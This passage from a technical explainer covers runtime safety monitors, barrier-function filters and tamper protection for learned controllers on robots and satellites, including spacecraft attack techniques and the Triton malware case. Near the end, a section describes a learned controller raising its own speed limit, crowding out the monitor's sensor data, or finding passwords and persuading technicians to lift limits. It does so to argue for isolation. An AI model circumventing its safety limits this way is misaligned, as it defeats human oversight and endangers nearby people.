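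Written as mathematics, the filter chooses the command *u* that is closest to the controller's command *u*₀ and satisfies one inequality for each limit:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖², subject to all the inequalities

The inequalities often come from control barrier functions. Such a function, *h*, measures how far the machine is from breaking a limit. It is positive within the limit and zero at its edge. The rule is that *h* may shrink only in proportion to its own size:

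dh/dt ≥ −γh

For a point moving towards a wall, *h* can be the remaining distance *d*. This distance shrinks at the closing speed *v*, so the rule becomes:

v ≤ γ × d

With γ = 0.5 per second, the point may approach the wall at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.2 metres away. If it always moves as fast as the rule allows, it covers half the remaining distance every 1.4 seconds and never reaches the wall. The table compares this rule with the fastest speed from which the point could stop before the wall if it braked at 0.5 metres per second squared.

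| Distance to the wall | Speed allowed by the barrier rule | Highest speed from which it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.71 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.45 m/s |

The barrier rule slows the point earlier and more gently. A larger γ lets the point keep its speed for longer but then requires harder braking.

A function is a control barrier function only if the machine always has a command available that satisfies the rule. To follow v = γd, the machine must brake at γ × v, which is 0.5 metres per second squared at a speed of 1 metre per second. If it can brake at only 0.3 metres per second squared, the designers must cap its speed at 0.6 metres per second or choose a smaller γ.

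People are harder to protect than walls because they move. If someone walks towards machine B at 1.6 metres per second, the gap shrinks even when the arm stands still. With γ = 2 per second and a gap of 1 metre, the arm may move towards the person at up to 0.4 metres per second. Once the gap is below 0.8 metres, the arm must back away, and it may not be able to do so quickly enough. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for moments when no command satisfies every inequality. On machine B, the backup would stop the arm.

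Filters of this kind already protect robots from programs that nobody has checked. The Robotarium is a laboratory that lets outside researchers run their own code on its small wheeled robots over the internet. Checking every program would take its staff too long, so a filter adjusts the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions.

### The docking rule

Satellites that approach each other need a similar rule. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, simulated 12-kilogram satellites flying around another satellite to inspect it. The permitted speed grows linearly with distance:

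speed ≤ 0.2 m/s + 2n × distance

Here *n* is 0.001027 radians per second, the rate at which the inspected satellite circles the Earth, or one orbit every 102 minutes. An inspector may move at up to 0.41 metres per second at a distance of 100 metres, and up to 0.22 at 10 metres. The constant 0.2 is the lowest speed limit, reached at zero distance. Without it, the limit would shrink to zero as the craft approached, and the craft could never quite finish docking.

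The slope of 2n suits orbital motion. A craft can coast around its neighbour on a closed ellipse without using fuel. If the ellipse lies in the orbital plane, the craft's speed never exceeds 2n times its distance from the neighbour, so the rule never forces it to brake while coasting on that path.

A separate rule in the same simulation requires each craft to be able to stop before a collision. With 1-newton thrusters, that rule alone would allow about 3.7 metres per second at 100 metres, nine times the docking rule's limit. The stopping rule is stricter only in about the last 30 centimetres before contact. The docking rule is so cautious because a thruster may fail during the approach, and a slow craft does less damage. It is also easy to obey, since it requires an acceleration of at most about 0.008 metres per second squared and the thrusters can provide 0.083.

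Dunlap and colleagues tested the limits using a controller designed to break them. It commanded five inspectors to fly towards the satellite and then beyond the permitted range, but a single filter for all five kept them within every limit. That filter also succeeded from all 2,000 starting positions in a further test. When each craft had its own filter, about 9 per cent of the starting positions led to a failure. All the failures involved a rule against pointing a sensor at another inspector when the Sun was behind that inspector. Each filter relied on its craft having full thrust available to obey this rule, but sometimes the craft needed that thrust to obey other limits. Without the rule, the separate filters also succeeded every time.

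The filter could not enforce the fuel limit, because staying within the other limits uses fuel. Dunlap and colleagues used a Simplex switch for that limit. Before the fuel allowance ran out, a backup controller steered the spacecraft onto one of the closed ellipses and kept control from then on.

### LeLaR, the first neural attitude controller in orbit

On 30 October 2025, a neural network pointed an orbiting satellite in a chosen direction for the first time. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the test on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from the universities of Würzburg and Berlin, launched that January. The network learned entirely in simulation, by trying commands and receiving a reward for turning to the target quickly and staying there. The researchers varied the simulated satellite's mass distribution and other properties so that the network would cope with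 a real satellite that differed from the model.

Every second, the network received the last two seconds of sensor readings and sent a torque command to each of three spinning wheels. In the first test, it brought the satellite within 1 degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds and held that direction for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording.

The team had tightened the safety limits before this test but after the network's original training, so they then trained it further to respect the new limits. On 15 December it completed all six turns of a varied test. On 17 December it made the same turn seven times and came within 1 degree each time, after 44 to 96 seconds. The satellite's standard controller, a conventional formula, came that close in two of the six varied turns and three of the seven repeated ones. The comparison was unfair to the standard controller, because the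 satellite's original mission needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees and nobody had retuned the formula after launch.

The accuracy figures come from InnoCube's own gyroscopes, which measure rotation but not absolute direction. The figures therefore measure how closely the network followed the gyroscopes' estimate, which could have drifted.

A set of software limits called the Safety Cage constrained the tests. The first test had stricter caps on wheel speed, and later tests limited two wheels to 1,500 revolutions per minute and the third to 700. The Safety Cage also limited how quickly the wheels could speed up. If the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis, the Safety Cage would switch off the network, and the satellite would stay idle until an operator reset it. Each unsupervised experiment could last at most 15 minutes.

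Capping the wheels' speed also limits how fast a faulty network can spin the satellite, because a wheel that speeds up turns the satellite the other way. Based on the published figures for the wheels and the body, a satellite starting at rest could reach about 12 degrees per second around its two short axes. It turns more easily around its long axis and could reach about 24 degrees per second, so the separate limit of 20 was still needed there.

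The Safety Cage meets the definition of a hard-coded constraint relative to the network, which produced only three torque values and could not change the limits. Operators could change them by radio.

Idling was a suitable backup on InnoCube, unlike on machine D, because the satellite has solar panels on all its long sides and gathers enough power even while tumbling.

The Safety Cage never had to switch off the network, which is encouraging evidence about the network but means the flights did not test the shutdown.

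### The AFRL flight

AFRL (2026) announced a second flight on 28 July 2026. Its staff sent a neural network to a small satellite, and within a single orbit the network steered the satellite towards its objective and avoided hazardous conditions without human help. This appears to be the flight described earlier, in which a network kept a sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

The satellite also carried two kinds of safeguard, a watchdog and guardrails. The watchdog, as AFRL calls it, detects when the network is approaching a situation that engineers have not verified, so that a backup can take over. It is very different from a watchdog timer, which only detects that a program has stopped. The guardrails compare the satellite's state and the network's outputs with fixed limits and intervene as the satellite nears a limit.

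Both safeguards ran in "shadow mode", recording what they would have done without acting. This can reveal false alarms without a needless intervention affecting the satellite, but it cannot show that an intervention works. If a guardrail would have stopped a turn at 48.5 degrees, the recording continues with the turn the network actually made, so it doesn't show whether the satellite would have settled safely. AFRL published no figures on how often either safeguard would have intervened.

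### Robots on the ground

Recent tests on the ground have let the backup take over. Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system for two laboratory machines: a Furuta pendulum, which is a rod that a motor keeps upright by swinging the arm beneath it, and a small wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. The pendulum's monitor used a calculated set of states from which the backup could still restore balance. No simple equations described everything that could endanger the rover, so its monitor used limits on speed and distance to obstacles.

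The backup could also take over when the network's output came too late, which matters because a learned controller's response time can vary a lot. Nesti and colleagues report that the switch prevented failures of the learned component on both machines. This is good evidence that the design works on real hardware, but neither machine did factory work near people.

Bansal and colleagues work on self-driving vehicles, whose problems resemble those of a factory's robot carts. An earlier system from the same line of research, Perception Simplex, pairs a learned obstacle detector with a conventional one that uses laser scans. Engineers can prove that the conventional detector will find any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. They can then calculate the maximum speed at which the vehicle can still stop for every obstacle the detector is certain to find. If the learned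 detector misses an obstacle, the safety system stops the vehicle.

### The computing cost

Processors that survive radiation in space tend to be slower than ordinary ones, and a filter has to finish its calculation within each control cycle. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed a network and several filters for the inspection task. They estimated that ten cycles per second would be enough, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each cycle. The table gives their results on a radiation-tolerant processor.

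| What the processor ran | Typical time | Longest time observed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.03 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Network and a filter with limits calculated beforehand | 0.15 ms | 2 ms |
| Network and a filter that simulates 20 steps of the backup | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| Network and a filter that solves a harder, step-by-step version of the problem | 4 to 13 ms | 60 seconds, when the test cut it off |

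The first two filters are easily fast enough. The last one typically seems fast enough too, but a satellite turning at 0.5 degrees per second would turn 30 degrees while waiting a minute for an answer. Dunlap and colleagues think a better solver could shorten these delays. Any filter whose worst-case time is uncertain also needs a timer that starts the backup if no answer arrives in time.

Power may be a greater problem than speed. The tested processor can draw up to 40 watts, but machine D has only 20 watts available in safe mode. D would have to switch this processor off, so its backup controller needs a smaller computer. InnoCube's microcontroller runs at only 40 megahertz, yet it needed 38 milliseconds for each pass through the network, less than 4 per cent of the one-second cycle.

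### Bad sensors and wrong models

A monitor cannot detect a danger that does not show in its sensor readings. One axis of InnoCube's gyroscope was off by about 0.76 degrees per second before the LeLaR team corrected it. An orientation estimate based on the uncorrected readings would have been wrong by about 76 degrees after 100 seconds. If machine D's network and monitor shared such an estimate, the monitor could let the camera point straight at the Sun. D's monitor should therefore have a Sun sensor that the network's estimate does not depend on.

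Engineers can also check the data, for example by testing whether readings keep arriving and are plausible. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, since wrong data might lead it to fly the aircraft into the ground. Withholding recovery is sensible with a pilot on board, but on machine D it would leave the network unsupervised, so failed sensors should trigger safe mode instead.

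The predictions can also be wrong. The LeLaR network completed the seven repeated turns in 14 to 38 seconds in simulation but took 44 to 96 seconds in orbit. One reason was that the simulation did not include a delay in InnoCube's wheels, which sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. If machine D's backup had to switch on wheels like these, the satellite would turn another 10 degrees before braking began. This would move the takeover point from 48.5 to 58.5 degrees, so it would be better to keep the wheels running.

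Designers can allow for such errors by making the monitor check every possibility within a stated range instead of a single prediction. If machine B's distance sensor can be off by up to 0.1 metres, the barrier rule becomes v ≤ γ × (d − 0.1), and the permitted speed at 0.2 metres falls from 0.1 to 0.05 metres per second. The guarantee then holds as long as the real errors stay within the range, but the machine has a smaller region to work in.

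### Too little room and too many interventions

Added margins can leave a machine with little room to work. Bansal and colleagues report that Perception Simplex can slow a vehicle's progress considerably even when the learned detector makes no mistakes. They propose that the safety system first send the violated limit back to the learned system, which then calculates a new action. The safety system checks this action and uses its own safe response only if the new action also fails. The safety proof is short because every action that reaches the vehicle has either passed the check or come from the safety system. On machine B, the model could use the violated limit to choose a path further from the person, so the safety system would not have to stop the arm.

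Bansal and colleagues also propose that the safety system use some learned outputs, such as the position of lane markings. They argue that this can preserve the guarantee if the output does not depend on the function that the safety system is checking. This argument is harder to accept because the lane detector and the obstacle detector may use the same camera, so a dirty lens could produce errors in both (a common-cause failure). In European machinery, a learned component that performs a safety function would also need to be assessed by a notified body.

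People lose patience with a monitor that intervenes too early. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in their requirements. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

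Frequent switching between controllers also causes problems. Suppose machine D's network keeps steering towards the Sun. The backup takes over at 48.5 degrees and turns the camera away, the monitor hands control back at 48.6, and the network steers towards the Sun again. Repeating this cycle wears out the wheels and can interrupt other equipment. Nesti and colleagues also warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable, even if each works well alone.

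The usual remedy is to set stricter conditions for returning control to the network than for switching to the backup. Machine D's backup could keep control until the camera is 55 degrees from the Sun and almost at rest. After several interventions within an hour, only an operator should be able to reactivate the network. A filter avoids most abrupt switching, and training can reduce the number of interventions. In the later training, the LeLaR researchers penalised rotation above 10 degrees per second, half the speed at which the Safety Cage would have acted.

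Monitors can also conflict. An aircraft may have to enter a forbidden zone to avoid the ground, and separate monitors for the two limits would then command opposite manoeuvres. Designers can rank the limits beforehand so that avoiding the ground comes first. They can also use a single monitor that searches for a manoeuvre satisfying both limits, but this takes more work to build and verify.

### When runtime assurance does not fit

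Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller could do the job, or if engineers can verify the main controller by exhaustive checks or ordinary testing. It may also be unnecessary if a failure would endanger neither people nor the mission. A monitor adds cost, parts that can break and software that attackers can target, and engineers have to verify it as carefully as any other safety device.

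This kind of monitor would therefore add little to machine A, or to machine C if ground staff have simulated its stored commands. It suits machines B and D, whose tasks need controllers that no one can check completely.

Even there, Hobbs and colleagues do not see it as a substitute for confidence in the main controller. If a network kept reaching its limits, the backup would control machine D most of the time, and the satellite would take few pictures.

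Like any fixed limit, runtime assurance protects only against dangers that the machine can measure. It also needs a backup that can bring the machine to safety, but a humanoid that has already started to fall may have no safe movement left.

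## Protecting the constraint from faults, attackers and the machine itself

No safety limit is incorruptible against everything, since anyone who can physically reach a chip can destroy it. Calling a limit incorruptible is useful only if you also say what cannot change it. For example, a limit might survive any particle that strikes its memory, yet anyone who knows the maintenance password could still change it.

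*Corruption* is any accidental or deliberate change to the hardware, software or data that a safety function depends on. It can come from physical faults, attackers or the machine's own controller, and a defence against one source may not work against another. For example, storing three copies of a limit protects it well against radiation, but an attacker who can write to one copy can probably write to all three.

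### Faults in memory

A fast particle can flip a bit in a memory chip without damaging the chip. Engineers call this an upset. Upsets are common in orbit. On the ground, worn memory cells and electrical disturbances are more likely than particles to change a stored value.

A single flipped bit can make a stored limit far too loose or too strict. Suppose machine D stores its limit of 48.5 degrees from the Sun as 485 tenths of a degree, or 111100101 in binary. If the first 1 becomes a 0, the stored number drops to 229, and the safety device won't start braking until the camera is 22.9 degrees from the Sun, far inside the 45-degree zone. If the 0 just before that first 1 becomes a 1, the limit rises to 99.7 degrees, and even the craft's safe-mode orientation, with the camera 90 degrees from the Sun, would count as a violation.

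Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that reveal which bit has changed. A small version uses seven numbered positions. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If the bit in position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 6, so the circuit flips that bit back. But if positions 3 and 5 both flip, the same two checks fail, and the circuit flips the bit in position 6, which was correct. One more check bit covering all the positions lets the circuit detect a double error but not repair it. Computer memory commonly applies the same principle, with eight check bits for every 64 bits of data.

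The Aerospace Corporation maintains SPARTA, a public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them. Its page *Using fault management system against you* recommends that a spacecraft routinely check its memory, correct single errors and identify the addresses of errors it cannot correct. The spacecraft should respond to uncorrectable errors itself, because operators may not see the data until much later. If the damaged address holds a safety limit, machine D could reload the limit from a protected copy or enter safe mode.

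Designers can also keep three copies of a limit and use the value on which at least two agree. Suppose each copy has a probability *p* of one in a million of being upset between repairs, where a repair means comparing the copies and rewriting any that differs. The vote fails if two or three copies are wrong:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p² = 3 in a trillion

Repairing the copies is as important as having them. If machine D holds 1,000 such settings and repairs their copies every hour, it will lose a setting about once in 38,000 years. If it never repairs them, each copy has a 0.9 per cent chance of being wrong after a year, and D has about a one in five chance of having lost at least one setting.

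All these figures assume that upsets are independent. If one upset in a thousand also corrupts a second copy, perhaps because the copies are neighbours on the same chip, the vote fails about three times in a billion, a thousand times as often as if the upsets were independent. This is the same common-cause problem as in the gate interlock, and designers reduce it by putting the copies on separate chips. Voting also cannot help when all three copies hold the same wrong value, as they would after a mistaken upload.

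Attackers can exploit faults. SPARTA describes attackers who act during natural peaks in radiation, hoping that an upset will push the spacecraft into a recovery mode in which it accepts more commands.

### The Triton attack

In June and again in August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, according to the FBI. Such controllers shut down a plant in an emergency, roughly as the safety relay does for machine A. The US government has attributed Triton to TsNIIKhM, a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

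The attack failed. ITPro Today's *Schneider Exec on Why Triton Malware Still Matters* (2018) reports that the malware accidentally triggered the emergency shutdown it was meant to suppress, which helped lead to its discovery. A safety controller that shuts the plant down when it detects an internal fault leaves an attacker little room for error. But the plant was also lucky, because a more careful attacker might have left the controllers unable to shut it down while they still appeared to work.

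Two lapses had left the controllers exposed. Their key switch was in the "program" position, which allows changes, during the attack, according to a report by the security company Dragos cited in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The safety system was also connected to the plant's operations network, against recommended practice.

The controllers' manufacturer, Schneider Electric, told its customers to isolate safety controllers from the rest of the plant's communications. It also told them to turn the key to "program" only while configuring a controller, and otherwise to remove the key and store it securely. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch is in program mode. It also advised cleaning any laptop that has been on another network before connecting it to the safety network.

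### Separate networks, one-way links and keys

If the safety network is separate, an attacker who has broken into the office computers has no direct route to the safety controller. But factories want data from their safety controllers, for instance to find out why a machine keeps stopping, so people are always tempted to connect the two networks.

A one-way link can supply the data without opening a route back, because it has a light source at one end, a light sensor at the other, and no hardware for sending in the opposite direction. Machine B's safety controller could report every stop through such a link, and an attacker who controlled all the factory's other computers could not use it to send a command back. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to repeat the important ones. Updates need another way in, usually a technician's laptop, which is why the Canadian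 advice about laptops matters.

The protection a key switch gives depends on its wiring. If a program reads the switch's position to decide whether to accept changes, an attacker who has altered the program can ignore the key. If the switch physically disconnects the line that lets the memory accept new data, no program can write to the memory until someone turns the key. The second design is better for any machine a technician can reach, but it is no use on a satellite, where nobody can turn the key.

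### Signed software and authenticated commands

A digital signature lets a machine check who approved its software. The manufacturer reduces the software to a short number, called a hash, which changes if even one bit of the software changes. The manufacturer then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The machine holds a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so an attacker who copies everything on the machine still cannot sign a false update.

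A checksum is a short number calculated from the data without using a secret. It detects accidental changes well, but an attacker who alters a speed limit can calculate a new checksum to match.

Many machines check signatures when they start, a process called secure boot. A small program in read-only memory verifies the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on. If a check fails, the machine stays in its safe state or loads an earlier version. A flaw in correctly signed software can still let an attacker in after these checks, so IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* slightly overstates the protection when it says that manipulated firmware has no chance of running. A satellite may also run for years between restarts, so it needs to repeat the checks during operation.

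Old software is another weak point, because a version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. A machine can refuse any version older than the one it is running, except for a single trusted fallback.

For short commands, a ground station and a satellite can share a secret key. The ground station uses the key to calculate a code from each command and sends the code with the command. The satellite repeats the calculation and discards the command if the codes differ. Longer codes are harder to guess, and a 128-bit code is practically impossible to guess. A 32-bit code has 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker who sends 100 guesses a second during a ten-minute pass makes 60,000 guesses, so they would succeed about once in 72,000 passes, or once a century at two passes a day.

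An attacker might record a genuine command and resend it later. To prevent this, the ground station includes a counter in each command, and the satellite rejects any command with a count it has already accepted.

None of these methods shows that an update or a command is correct. The settings that led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi came from their own operators, so they would have passed any signature check.

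### Attacks through safe mode

A spacecraft in trouble has to be easy for its operators to reach, which can also make it easier to attack. According to SPARTA, safe mode in many designs accepts extra commands, switches to other receivers or relaxes the checks against repeated commands. Some craft can bypass encryption in safe mode, presumably so that operators can still get through if the decryption equipment fails.

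An attacker can wait for a craft to enter safe mode, which longer ground contacts, a slow data signal or a public announcement may reveal. An attacker may also trigger safe mode, for example by feeding the craft false readings, and then send commands that look like part of the recovery.

SPARTA advises against any mode that can disable cryptography on the command link, and it recommends keeping encryption and authentication on in safe mode. But if a craft's only decryption unit fails, even its owners can't command it. A second unit with its own keys adds mass and cost, but it solves that problem without opening the link to attackers.

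SPARTA also describes a "cyber-safe mode", in which the spacecraft shuts down everything nonessential and runs only software and settings that engineers have validated. The software for this mode must be stored in hardware-protected memory and cannot be modifiable. SPARTA's newer description of the mode, in *Complete compromise or corruption of running state*, requires the hardware to block changes by the normal flight software, ordinary commands and other untrusted routes, but a mission may still allow updates through a separately authorised process that verifies them and preserves a trusted version.

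The newer wording is more practical. If Hitomi's thruster settings had been impossible to change, they would have been wrong from the day the satellite extended its boom. Its operators needed a safer way to change them, with a proper check of the new values.

Attackers can also target the limits directly by rewriting the tables that hold the thresholds, freezing a counter or delaying a protective response just long enough to finish what they are doing. SPARTA treats documents about fault protection as sensitive because someone who knows a threshold can keep a reading just below it. Secrecy is a reasonable extra precaution but a poor main defence, since documents leak. If the designers include enough margin, a machine held just short of its limit is still safe.

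Defensive software can itself be dangerous on a satellite. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, recommends designing such software on the assumption that malicious software is already running somewhere on the craft, that nobody knows where, and that no person can respond quickly enough. The article ranks safety violations as worse than security violations because a safety violation can damage or destroy the satellite. SPARTA similarly rules out automatic attack responses that are incompatible with the craft's fault protection. If a defensive program on machine D restarted a suspicious computer in the middle of a burn, it could leave a thruster valve open. The program should therefore be subject to the same cut-off timers as the neural network.

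### Keeping the controller away from its own limits

A learned controller can raise its own limits without any ill intent. Suppose machine B keeps learning in service and scores a point for every part it picks, while its safety device slows the arm whenever someone comes near. A command that raised the speed limit would improve the score. If the controller can issue that command, it may discover it by trial and error, just as it discovers a better grip.

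A programming error that writes to the wrong part of memory can also change the limit, as can an attacker who has taken over the controller. Removing the controller's write access protects the limit in all these cases, without anyone having to work out which is most likely. The Machinery Regulation's ban on hazardous learned changes supports the same approach.

The cleanest arrangement is to run the safety program on a separate processor with its own memory and a narrow connection to the controller. Machine B's controller could send only six numbers, one speed for each joint. The safety processor would discard any message that did not consist of six numbers within the permitted range, and the protocol would include no message for changing a limit. If both programs have to share a processor, hardware memory protection can keep the controller out of the safety program's memory, but the two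 still share a power supply, a clock and any flaws in the chip.

Letting the controller read the limits, however, usually makes the machine both safer and more productive. If it knows where the arm has to slow down, it can plan a path that stays clear of people.

A controller can also defeat a limit without changing it. SPARTA describes how valid messages can crowd out more important ones when they are repeated at a high rate on a spacecraft's internal data connections. If machine D's neural network shared a connection with the Sun sensor and sent commands constantly, the monitor might stop receiving the angle it has to check. Separate wiring or reserved time slots prevent this, and the monitor should treat a missing reading as a fault. On machine B, the arm could push a crate in front of the scanner, so the scanner needs to be where the arm and its load cannot block it.

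A general-purpose model with access to the factory's network has more ways to get around the constraint. It might find a maintenance password in a shared folder or persuade a technician to raise the speed limit. The manufacturer may also use AI agents to write software, including the safety program. People should therefore review every change to that program before signing it, and no agent should have access to the signing key.

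SPARTA's advice on learned software has become more cautious. An older entry recommended using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to detect anomalies on a spacecraft and ignore malicious data. The current entry warns against assuming that such a system will respond correctly to new attacks. It says that learning during operation should be off unless specifically authorised, bounded and validated, and that a trusted safety mechanism must constrain whatever the system does.

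### Permanent limits and repairable ones

Read-only memory stops attackers from changing a safety constraint, but it also stops engineers from correcting it. This is a modest drawback on a factory robot, where a technician can replace the chip, but on a satellite a wrong value remains for the whole mission.

| Arrangement | What an attacker who controls the other software can do | What happens if engineers find a mistake |
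|---|---|---|
| Limit in read-only memory | Nothing to the limit itself | It stays until someone replaces the chip |
| Signed, logged updates | Change the limit with a stolen key or through a flaw in the signature check | They send a new version |
| Fixed core with adjustable settings | Change a setting, but only within a fixed range | They can correct the settings but not the core |

The last arrangement suits machine D. Its read-only program would stop the turn when the angle to the Sun reached the limit, and would accept only limits within a fixed range, for example 47 to 70 degrees. If a wheel wore out and braked half as hard, the operators could raise the limit from 48.5 to 51 degrees. The program would reject a corrupted value of 22.9. The lowest value it would accept, 47, would let the camera turn to within 43.5 degrees of the Sun with healthy wheels, only 1.5 degrees inside the forbidden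 zone. An attacker who set the limit to 70 could spoil a lot of photography but would not damage the camera.

In a safety function, the rule that a small thruster must close after one second is a good candidate for read-only memory because it depends on the design of the craft, which will not change in orbit. Sensor corrections and braking distances are worse candidates because they depend on parts that age. A large program is also a poor candidate because it probably contains undiscovered mistakes.

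For the parts that can change, an update to machine D could go through five steps:

1. Two people at the control centre approve the new version and sign it on a device with no network connection.
2. The satellite stores the new version beside the old one and checks its signature, version number and settings.
3. The satellite points its panels at the Sun, switches to the new version and tests it.
4. If no authenticated confirmation arrives from the ground within a day, the satellite goes back to the old version.
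5. The satellite records the change in a log that the neural network cannot edit.

The automatic return to the old version guards against an update that breaks the radio link. It would not have saved Mars Global Surveyor, because the wrong settings did no harm for five months. That update went to the wrong memory address, and the operators would have had a better chance of noticing the error if they had read back the craft's memory and compared it with its intended contents.

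European law increasingly favours designs that can be repaired. On machine B, a replaceable chip might satisfy the Machinery Regulation's rule that people must always be able to correct a self-evolving machine, although a signed update would be quicker. IBF Solutions points out that security flaws are unavoidable over a machine's life, often 20 years or more. For other connected products, Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) reports that several draft standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act require manufacturers to be able to update products after sale. The Act takes full effect in December 2027.

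### Cryptography on long-lived satellites

A signature check can fail if the mathematics behind it is broken, which may happen while a satellite is still in service. SHA-1, a method of calculating hashes, became a US standard in 1995. In February 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a signature on one would also be valid for the other. A large enough quantum computer could also break the most widely used signature methods. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology therefore published its first three post-quantum standards, FIPS 203, 204 and 205, designed to withstand such computers.

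The SHA-1 result strengthens the case against making one signature method permanent. If machine D launches in 2027 and works for fifteen years, its method has to hold until 2042. If the method failed in 2031 and the check was fixed in read-only memory, the operators could no longer trust the check and would have no way to replace it. The result did not let anyone forge satellite updates at will, however. An attacker would still have to prepare both files, get the operators to sign the harmless one, and have a suitable transmitter and a good knowledge of the craft.

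Designers can require two signatures on every update, made with unrelated methods, so that an attacker has to break both. They can also let operators replace the signature method itself through an update that carries both signatures. The newer methods produce longer signatures. One made with ML-DSA, a US post-quantum standard, takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. Over an emergency link at 100 bits per second, the newer signature takes more than three minutes to send and the older one about five seconds. The longer delay is acceptable for a rare update but not for every command, which is another reason to authenticate short commands with a shared key.

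### The Machinery Regulation's rules on corruption

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation is entitled "Protection against corruption". It sets out duties that apply to machine B as follows:

- Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. A technician's laptop or the manufacturer's cloud service must not be able to make the arm move dangerously.
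- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them adequately against accidental and intentional corruption. On machine B, these would include the safety controller's program, its speed limit and the map of the area its scanner watches.
- Hardware that carries signals or data for access to critical software needs the same protection. An example is the socket through which technicians load new settings.
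- The machine must be able to show at any time, in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software, its configuration and the relevant hardware, whether they are legitimate or not.

The duty to record legitimate changes makes sense because a machine cannot distinguish a password's owner from someone who stole it. Section 1.2.1 also requires the log of interventions and new versions of safety software to cover five years after each upload. This log and the one-year record of safety-related decisions serve only to demonstrate compliance. For wireless control, a failed or faulty connection must not create a hazard.

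These rules do little about workers who bypass a guard. A substitute actuator taped to a gate switch does not change any software, so the log may contain nothing unusual.

The regulation does not define "adequately". *Von der Schwachstelle zur Norm* (Stein and Sonnenburg, 2025) reported that the European Commission planned to issue a guide explaining the regulation's terms and duties by January 2027. One of the five groups working on the guide deals with corruption.

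### The draft standard EN 50742

CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, is writing EN 50742 to turn these duties into technical requirements. It was still unpublished on 5 October 2026, when IBF Solutions reported that the final draft had gone to the national standards bodies for the last vote. Even after publication, the standard will give manufacturers a legal presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal cites it. Some manufacturers may therefore have to show compliance another way when the regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027.

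CENELEC's draft of December 2025 shows how the standard will probably work. Designers first identify the machine's hazards in an ordinary risk assessment. They then look for ways someone could corrupt the measures that protect against those hazards. They should eliminate each weakness, for example by removing an unnecessary socket. If they cannot, they must make it harder to exploit and tell users about any weakness that remains.

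In this assessment, the security level for each safety function depends on how easily an attack could succeed and how severe the injury would be. The likelihood that someone will want to attack a particular machine is excluded because, according to the draft, it is unpredictable. The maker of a robot for small bakeries therefore cannot argue that nobody would want to attack it.

| Level | Intended for | Checks on stored software and settings | Checks when someone installs safety software |
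|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Completely isolated safety systems | None | None |
| 1 | Low attack potential | At start-up, for example with a checksum | No check of origin |
| 2 | Moderate attack potential | At start-up and periodically | Check of origin, for example with a signature |
| 3 | Significant or critical attack potential, such as an internet connection | Cryptographic, at start-up and periodically | Cryptographic signature |

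From level 1 upwards, the machine must also show evidence of physical tampering, such as a broken seal, and changes must be authorised. Level 3 adds secure boot and requires each person, program or device that can make changes to identify itself uniquely. Manufacturers who already follow IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, can use selected requirements from it instead of these levels.

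Machine A's gate interlock, with its two wires and a relay, has no data connection, so it would belong at level 0. If machine B's safety controller is on a network with internet access, it probably needs level 3. Its designers could lower the level by isolating the controller, which may be cheaper than adding cryptography.

Levels 1 and 2 give rather little protection against deliberate changes to stored settings, because both accept a checksum. At level 2, the check at installation should stop a false update, but an attacker who bypasses the installation process could alter a limit and its checksum together. A manufacturer whose safety processor can handle cryptographic checks has good reason to use them at level 2 as well.

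Security measures must not weaken the safety function. The draft gives the example of cryptography that slows the safety function's response. During any extra delay in machine B, the person moves towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves towards the person at 1.5. If verifying each message from the scanner takes 20 milliseconds, the protective distance has to grow by about 6 centimetres.

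The draft also requires each log entry to show the type of change and include a time or a counter, so that investigators can put events in order. The machine has to keep entries for at least five years, protect them against tampering and record any deletion of the log. It does not have to keep the old software. An investigator might therefore learn that version 7 replaced version 6 the day before an accident but have no copy of version 6 to compare it with, so manufacturers should archive every version they release.

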